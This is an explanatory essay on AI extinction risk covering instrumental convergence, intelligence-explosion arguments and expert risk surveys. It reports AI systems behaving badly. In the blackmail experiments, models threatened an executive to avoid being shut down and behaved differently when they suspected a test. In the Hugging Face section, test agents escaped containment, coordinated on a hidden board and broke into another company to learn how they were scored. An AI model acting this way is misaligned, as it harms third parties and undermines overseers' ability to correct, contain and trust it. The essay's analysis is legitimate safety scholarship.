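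Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent Go program could consider whether it ought to care about something else, but it could only judge other goals by its present one. It would therefore choose the goal that led to more victories at Go, which would nearly always be the goal it already had. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger machine orders a paperclip-maker to care about ecosystems instead. The stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip if the paperclip-maker refuses, and offers to build and maintain a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The paperclip-maker would then change its goal, because doing so would result in more paperclips.

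Häggström also argues that greater intelligence could make a moral belief harder to reach, because intelligence helps an agent avoid false beliefs as well as find true ones. A very intelligent machine won't conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. If "better" can only mean "better by this machine's goal", then for a machine that cares only about Go, keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of victories. The belief that keeping the promise is better would be false, so greater intelligence would help the machine avoid it.

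He concedes that objective morality could prevent such a conflict, but only if moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his own argument is partly circular because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. Even if all three conditions held, humans might not survive. If the true morality required maximising pleasure, a superintelligence that followed it might replace human brains with matter that produces more pleasure per kilogram.

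Häggström's reply answers the charge that the argument is invalid. The argument requires a machine that plans well across the whole world, and planning well doesn't require being moved by moral reasons. Successful embezzlers, for example, plan well without acting morally. His reply is less convincing as a prediction of what a real machine would do, because it assumes the machine consults a single, clearly defined goal whenever it considers changing that goal, and a trained system may not have one.

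Some philosophers also doubt that a rational agent must protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and their co-author argue that abandoning a goal doesn't count as failing to take the means to it, since by then the agent no longer has the goal. Häggström describes a less extreme possibility, which he credits to the researcher Stuart Armstrong: a machine that reflected on its goals might settle on one of several stable ones, depending on the goals it started with. Alignment researchers would then have to give it initial goals close enough to a good stable one.

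### Is power worth pursuing for most goals?

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help with a wide range of goals. Gallow rejects this inference. He writes that being a billionaire might help him with his plans, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people have answered that a superintelligence would have to sacrifice little to acquire such things. Gallow replies that a sacrifice is simply something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who calls it small has already assumed something about what the machine wants.

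Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength:

- *Goal realisation*: power would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- *Goal pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- *Catastrophic goal pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

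Only the last claim implies extinction, and Thorstad thinks that writers often defend only the first. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, power might be useful to a machine whose other goals weigh against taking it by force. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are somewhat sympathetic to this point and compare AI systems to countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy its rivals, because it may also care a little about their people.

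Several researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. In the best-known theorem, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues treat power as the ability to reach valuable states in the future. Suppose a machine can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose later between two others. If every ranking of the three outcomes is equally likely, its favourite will require staying on in two cases out of three. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, that would be true in 99 cases out of 100, and this is the sense in which "most" goals favour keeping options open.

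Thorstad argues that the theorem fails to establish catastrophic goal pursuit. In the toy example, the machine stays on to keep its options open but takes nothing from anyone, which is far short of catastrophe. The result also depends on counting all possible goals equally, but developers don't choose goals at random.

Gallow assumes, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether it would be more likely than chance to choose some acts over others. He finds that it would lean towards choices that leave less to luck, choices that preserve its present desires, and choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. If its only desire were to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, it would be irrational to build an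 empire first. He concludes that the tendencies he does find at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But he thinks the claim may be of little use for predicting what an agent will do, because one can't always say which of its options would give it more power. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that arguments for convergent goals need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

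These criticisms seriously weaken the idea that catastrophe follows from the nature of intelligence alone, but they have less force against a narrower worry about the goals companies are likely to want AI to pursue. Fetching milk is a short job with a clear end, whereas increasing a company's revenue has no natural end. Survival and resources would be useful to an agent with that goal for as long as it runs. Whether it would harm people to get them depends on what else it has learned to care about, and therefore on its training.

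Thorstad is fairly optimistic about training, though he accepts that it often goes wrong in small ways. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded a system for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. But he points out that these were very simple systems. He tried an example from Russell's book on GPT-4o, by then far from the best model available, asking whether it would give every living person tumours to find a cure for cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

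That is good evidence that language models can tell what people would object to. It is weaker evidence about how they act, because a system that understood morality perfectly but was not guided by it could give the same answer. To learn how models act, researchers have to put them in situations where doing the task conflicts with behaving well.

### Blackmail in a simulated company

In the most widely discussed experiment of this kind, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 leading models from several developers in invented companies. Each model worked as an assistant that could read and send emails on its own. In the best-known scenario, it had a harmless business goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having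 an affair. The researchers recorded whether the model used the affair to blackmail him.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Some models did so when they faced replacement, even though their goals didn't conflict with the company's, and some acted against the company when there was a conflict but no threat to replace them. Direct instructions not to do such things reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. In their written reasoning, models often acknowledged that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, a gap between stated ethics and behaviour that Thorstad's question to GPT-4o couldn't reveal.

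The 96 per cent blackmail rate comes from one carefully constructed scenario and can't be used to estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail its manager. The researchers deliberately closed off most of the harmless ways for the model to protect its goal, and they acknowledged that putting the affair so close to the threat may have made blackmail look like the expected next step. They also reported that they had seen no such behaviour in real use.

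Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in about 55 per cent of runs when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real, compared with under 7 per cent when it stated that it was in a test. This difference is hard to interpret. People worried about misalignment may take it as evidence that models behave better when they suspect that someone is watching, so that tests understate the danger. It is also possible that what a model writes about its situation does not determine its behaviour, and that a model that had already begun to treat the story as real was just continuing it.

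In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) question how researchers study "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. They compare this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes to use language. Some psychologists announced striking successes, and a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky learned many signs. But when his trainer, Herbert Terrace, studied the recordings, he concluded that Nim was largely responding to prompts from his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar faults. Researchers rely too heavily on striking anecdotes and describe models in words such as "wants" and "pretends" without a clear theory of what would count as wanting or pretending. They call for better control conditions and more careful language.

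Their advice is sound, and it applies especially to any claim that a model blackmails people because it wants to survive. Lynch and colleagues included control conditions, and the differences between them show that a model's situation affects its conduct. But we can't tell from these differences whether the model has a lasting preference for staying on or is playing the part of a machine under threat, having read many examples of one. The harm to the executive in the scenario is much the same in either case.

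### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were being tested on their ability to break into computer systems, and were supposed to be isolated from the outside world and from one another. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that its agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them.

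METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

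People who fear misaligned AI can read this as a case of agents pursuing their own goals. If they are right, similar agents should seek access and allies even when no score is at stake, and try to keep their gains after a test ends. Fixing the scoring system wouldn't stop these agents, because they would find other uses for power.

A second explanation is that training taught the agents to get high scores by any available means. Developers reward a model for its score, and a model that learns to look for weaknesses in the scoring will often score well. This explanation predicts that agents will concentrate on whatever determines their scores, that the behaviour will become rarer if developers stop rewarding it, and that agents will show much less interest in other people's computers when nobody is scoring them.

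Poor security is a third possible explanation. OpenAI had told the agents to break into things, and the barriers around the test failed, so agents with no skill at deception could have caused the same damage. If so, incidents should happen where containment is weak, and the same agents should do no harm outside the test once they are properly contained.

METR's finding about motive fits the second explanation best. Weak barriers explain how the agents got out, but not why so many were interested in the scoring. The evidence for goals that outlast the test is weaker, since the agents were mainly interested in the test itself. The second explanation still describes misalignment, because nobody at OpenAI intended the agents to attack another company to learn how their work would be marked. The attack also resembles Omohundro's 2008 prediction that a chess robot would try to break into other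 machines. A narrow goal can lead to a broad intrusion without any wish for power over humanity. The attack doesn't show that such agents would seek that power, which would require goals that extend well beyond a test.

### What developers conclude about their own models

Developers publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model and what they found, and some now publish separate assessments of misalignment. In October 2025, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk very low but not completely negligible. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and lacked the skill to carry out complicated sabotage undetected.

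This was the same model that had chosen blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. Both findings can be true because a model can behave badly in a contrived emergency without pursuing any plan from one conversation to the next. But half of Anthropic's case rested on the model's limited skill, and that half weakens as models improve. The other half depends on tests of the model's goals, which are harder to trust if the model can recognise a test. Anthropic noted in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published a month before the pilot report, that the model had sometimes remarked that it thought it was being tested.

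Both documents predate the attack on Hugging Face. In September 2026, Hubinger still called the risk from present models low. This fits his fear of extinction only if he expects later systems to be much more capable, or much worse aligned, than the models people can test today.

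## Could an AI become able to overpower humanity?

Many people who share Hubinger's fear expect AI systems to become far more capable soon, because they think AI will speed up its own development. Some critics doubt that this acceleration can last. Others doubt that even a brilliant machine could turn its abilities into control over people.

### How machines might improve themselves

The philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the steps of Good's intelligence explosion in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). People first build an AI as intelligent as they are, using a method they can keep improving. Having a child also produces human intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to get a much cleverer child. People then improve the AI method and get a system somewhat more intelligent than any person. Since that system is better than people at designing AI, it can design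 a successor better than itself, and the successor can do the same. After enough rounds, the latest system is as far beyond people in intelligence as people are beyond mice.

The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 25 generations bring roughly a tenfold gain. That takes 25 years if a generation takes a year, and six months if it takes a week. Either way, intelligence grows at a constant rate, like compound interest, and the rate rises only if the feedback is stronger.

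In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strongly advances in AI lead to further advances. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Efficiency gains affect later progress in two ways. Past discoveries can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find further improvements.

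The total strength of the feedback is the sum of these effects. At a strength of 1, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes next month's improvement 1 per cent larger, so efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate. Growth slows if the strength is below 1, unless somebody adds researchers or chips, and speeds up if it is above 1, even if nobody does. In this table, efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time, and the numbers of researchers and chips stay constant.

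| Strength of feedback | Months taken by each of the first five doublings | Time for a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | about 75 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | about 10 years |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | about 3 years 4 months |

In the last row, the doublings become so short that efficiency would be infinite after 41 months. No real system could do that, because the feedback would weaken as the system approached some limit. For example, if a program already runs at half the greatest possible speed, an engineer can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask whether AI could sustain an acceleration at all, and they expect some accelerations to be "growth spurts" that soon run out.

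### Thorstad's case against an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the philosophers who predict an intelligence explosion have not given enough evidence for the growth it needs. He thinks so large a claim requires strong evidence, and he sees several reasons to expect growth to slow. Ideas usually get harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues estimated that continuing to double the number of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process, and chips are limited by the energy and materials they need. Finally, better hardware has brought diminishing gains in ability. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, while the ratings of chess programs rose roughly in a straight line.

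Chalmers tried to answer the worry about diminishing returns by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggested that a fairly small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to help invent the computer, when the average person invents nothing important. Thorstad replies that the comparison shows at most what happens near the human level, and that returns could still fall long before a machine became a hundred times as intelligent.

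In Bostrom's version, a system's rate of improvement is the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. In one scenario, he assumes that recalcitrance falls quickly, on the grounds that advances in hardware and software have doubled systems' intelligence every 18 months. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad replies that intelligence has grown far more slowly than that. Hardware has improved that quickly, but each improvement has added less intelligence than the last, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

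The chess example is weaker evidence of diminishing gains than it looks, because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Whether the gains from hardware are diminishing therefore depends on whether they are measured in rating points or odds, and intelligence has no agreed unit. It is safer to ask whether each gain helps researchers make the next one.

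Thorstad's critics also point out that diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration. Suppose that past discoveries alone give a feedback strength of 0.3, because new ideas are getting harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows. If better algorithms also produce better AI researchers, adding 0.8, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two founders of Mechanize, made a similar point about the whole economy in 2023. Such an acceleration might take years instead of weeks, but it would still leave governments little time to adapt.

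Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have yet to show that growth could overcome diminishing returns, though he doesn't claim that an explosion is impossible. He is right that a feedback loop alone is weak evidence for one. The outcome depends on how strong the loop is, and until recently nobody had the data to estimate that.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think such arguments give too much weight to what happens inside laboratories. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control.

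Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and institutions to adopt those products, which all happen at different speeds. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put them where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a program for detecting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. A better model would remove some of these obstacles, but hospitals would still have to test it, and courts would have to decide who pays for its errors.

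Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, which they treat as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors but can do far more, because they have better tools and institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to use AI to increase their own power in the same way, and to keep control of it by limiting what it may do, monitoring it and building in ways to stop it. They think companies will mostly want this, because a product that nobody can control is hard to sell.

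They therefore doubt the story of the paperclip-maker. A machine would have to do smaller jobs sensibly before anyone let it run a factory. People would stop using a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch some quickly, long before it could threaten anyone. They accept that a system might deceive its testers, but regard catastrophic misalignment as by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

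Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred defence is resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. They argue that alignment can't provide this protection because whether an output is harmful often depends on how someone uses it. A chatbot asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a user who is marketing a product from one who is stealing passwords. Email filters and better security can stop the theft whichever model wrote the message. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies. They think this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power, so that one failure could do great damage.

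In July 2025 Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They thought general-purpose chatbots were already spreading much faster than the history of factories would suggest, since a doctor, for example, can consult one on her phone without waiting for the hospital to buy it. They also saw no reason to think human ability is close to the highest possible. They doubted that people could control much more capable systems without first aligning them, because a system trying to gain trust could do its small jobs perfectly.

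The gap between them narrowed that November, when several people from both sides published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. (*AI 2027* is the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.) They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until someone builds a strong form of AGI, that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon, and that nobody has solved alignment. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether and when such a system will arrive.

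Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence on adoption. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives in 2026, and about nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. But an intelligence explosion would start with AI companies using their own models to do research, so it wouldn't need hospitals or factories to adopt AI. The companies can start using a new model before releasing it.

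### Pinker and Alexander's open letters

In September 2026, Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate because Pinker's social media posts about AI had annoyed him. Pinker declined and made his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). Alexander replied with his own open letter.

Pinker objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals to people and on to an all-knowing machine. He says any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. (Shannon Vallor has a related objection to the word "superhuman".) Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 by any definition, and that he expects the same process to keep producing better models until they surpass people. He compares Pinker's objection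 to denying that a cruise ship is bigger than a person because size has several dimensions.

Alexander also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that a single factor accounts for about 80 per cent of the variation in models' benchmark scores. Models that are good at translation, for example, tend to be good at programming too. He concedes that today's models are much better at some things than others, but argues that if they keep improving, they will eventually beat people even at what they now do badly.

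The two men had argued about this before. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), Aaronson recalls that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker was more impressed by its blunders, such as failing to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get past such failures, and they did. Pinker now admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a report on his letter by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

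Alexander's predictions have been better here, but that doesn't establish how far the trend will go. A general factor in test scores also doesn't answer Pinker's point about experiments, because a machine better than every biologist would still have to wait for cells to grow.

Pinker also objects that stories like the paperclip-maker confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now* published by Popular Science, he explains that people combine reasoning with a desire to beat rivals because they evolved by natural selection, a competitive process. Engineers could build an intelligent system without that desire, he argues, because "being smart is not the same as wanting something."

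Bostrom could accept all of Pinker's argument, since the orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and instrumental convergence requires no desire to dominate. Pinker's point about evolution is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligent machines will be naturally aggressive. Gallow's doubts about whether most goals make power worth pursuing would give Pinker a better argument against Bostrom.

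Pinker also thinks the paperclip story wrongly assumes that a machine would pursue one goal regardless of the consequences. Present chatbots don't seem to do that, since they weigh many considerations and often refuse requests. But a system with several goals can still be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how a test was scored, and companies have strong reasons to train agents that persist until they finish a task.

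Finally, Pinker argues that warnings of doom do nothing to reduce the risks he takes seriously, which are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper controls. He recommends careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, legal responsibility and human control. He also accuses AI companies of releasing products recklessly, and notes that many of the people driving the race come from the community that warns about it. Alexander puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction at 20 per cent, and wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow development. Both would welcome stronger oversight. In practice, they disagree mainly about whether to slow down, because they differ on how likely the worst outcome is.

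Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which also covers consciousness, altruism and rationality.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, publishes the best-known measure of AI progress. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

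METR's January table implies that the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the recent doubling time nearer four months. Since January, METR has also corrected its method, which lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent, and it warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model with a 16-hour horizon also fails half of the 16-hour tasks, a failure rate that few employers would accept in work that nobody checks.

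Anthropic measures something closer to the feedback that Good had in mind. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and leading a quarter of the work need not speed up the whole by much. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go about 35 per cent faster.

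Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to estimate the strength of the feedback. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that research effort and efficiency have been growing at the same rate, so the process sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double effective research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent more effort for each point.

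To estimate the actual gain in productivity per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points account for all of that gain, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point appears to be rising.

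The result is less secure than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent suggests. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year, but one of the estimates they list is tenfold. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the requirement to about 7 per cent a point, which is below their estimate of 9 per cent. Other evidence would raise the requirement. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to running AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, companies are getting less progress from the same amount of effort.

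The index shows little sign of acceleration so far. Epoch AI, which maintains it, gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the 14-point annual trend Epoch reports since September 2024.

Some executives expect AI progress to speed up soon. In a November 2026 post described in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that forthcoming models could automate AI research and that "superintelligence is arriving". He was responding to Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. Mathematicians had not confirmed the proof, and even if they do, it might not mean similar progress in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to advance rapidly in mathematics first, because the answers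 are easy to check. They think this "narrow" acceleration could leave AI much less impressive at work where success is hard to judge.

### From skill at tasks to power over people

All of these figures measure performance on assigned work. In a typical METR task, the model gets a clear instruction and the tools it needs, and nobody tries to stop it. Taking power requires overcoming people who resist, and who can change their passwords, cut off the electricity or call the police. A model could do a month of programming without help and still fail at this.

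Some skills, such as hacking, do give power fairly directly. Success at hacking is also easy to check, since an attacker either gets into a system or doesn't. Even if AI progress accelerated only in narrow areas, it could therefore produce extremely good hackers. OpenAI's agents broke into a company that had never agreed to take part in their test. They were still far from controlling anyone, and to hold on to power they would have had to stay hidden, obtain computing power and prevent people from shutting them down.

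AI could also give some people power over everyone else. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, if progress accelerated, a small lead in skill could become a very large gap in power between companies or countries. Political leaders might use a temporary advantage to take over institutions. Alignment wouldn't prevent this, because an AI that did what such leaders wanted would make them stronger.

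For now, people can limit the growth of AI. AI needs chips, electricity and land, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Limiting AI would be much harder once hospitals, banks and armies relied on systems that nobody could safely switch off.

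## Should a possible extinction outrank harms that are certain?

Nobody can calculate a probability of extinction from the evidence on how AI systems behave or how fast they improve. People still estimate one, and those who want governments to put extinction first usually start their arguments from these estimates. Carlsmith reached his 5 per cent by multiplying the probabilities he assigned to a series of premises, but most of the other well-known figures come from surveys or one person's judgement.

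### What AI researchers estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, contacting people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those contacted. One question asked how likely it was that future progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

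AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10 per cent). It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question had doubled to 10 per cent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3 per cent. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more. They answered long before the attack on Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation, so neither event can explain the rise.

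Nine in ten of the people invited didn't reply. If those who worry about AI were keener to take part, the survey overstates the field's concern. It could also understate that concern, since it probably under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at these venues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) suggests how much the choice of respondents can matter. The audience at a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a slightly altered version of the question, and their median answer was about 50 per cent.

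Wording affects the answers too. In 2023 some respondents were asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control AI. Their median was 10 per cent, twice the median for the general question, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause either outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a group with settled views shouldn't produce this result. An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, objected to the question's framing. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method and attributes its poor reputation to misunderstandings, caused partly by the group's own very short account of the 2022 survey.

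The same respondents worried more about other harms than about extinction. In the latest round, 83 per cent thought that AI's role in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 77 per cent for large-scale manipulation of public opinion and 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals. On the pace of development, 34 per cent preferred faster progress and 34 per cent slower. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. A researcher can consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and worry more about other harms.

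### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament to find out whether specialists and good general forecasters agree. The 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters made predictions, exchanged arguments for months and revised their answers. The median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 per cent. For a catastrophe in which AI killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12 per cent among experts and about 2 per cent among superforecasters. The discussion did little to narrow the gap between the groups.

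The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them more, but they underestimated progress in AI even more than the experts did. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. However, underestimating progress in mathematics doesn't mean that they also underestimated the risk of extinction, which depends on how societies respond to danger as well as on what machines can do.

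In a later exercise, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts assumed that AI would advance rapidly by 2030. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and a 15 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause. Anyone who sees only a 50 per cent chance of such rapid progress would have to average the 10 per cent with an estimate for slower progress, which would presumably be lower.

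### Hubinger, Hinton and other individuals

The figure that reached the public in September 2026, a "greater than 10 per cent" chance of extinction within ten years, was Hubinger's personal estimate and came from neither project. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, speaking on the BBC's Newsnight on 9 September, said that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton's agreement adds the judgement of a distinguished scientist, though he was commenting on a number somebody else had chosen.

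Other estimates are higher, but they are hard to compare and should not be averaged, because they refer to different events over different periods. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes several. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction.

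In filmed interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10 per cent or more and called that figure absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, a Czech report, notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that they aren't a representative sample. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put it at 60 to 80 per cent, others called it low, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it.

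### Bostrom's argument from future generations

Deciding which harms to prioritise requires judging how much is at stake as well as how probable each harm is. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By this method, a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people counts as much as saving 100 for certain.

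In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom applied the method to everyone who might ever live. Earth may stay habitable for another billion years. If a billion people live on it at a time, each for about a century, there will be 10 million billion future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. Few projects for people alive today could match that. Bostrom concluded that anyone who wants to do the most good should give great weight to reducing existential risk. This is the classic argument for longtermism.

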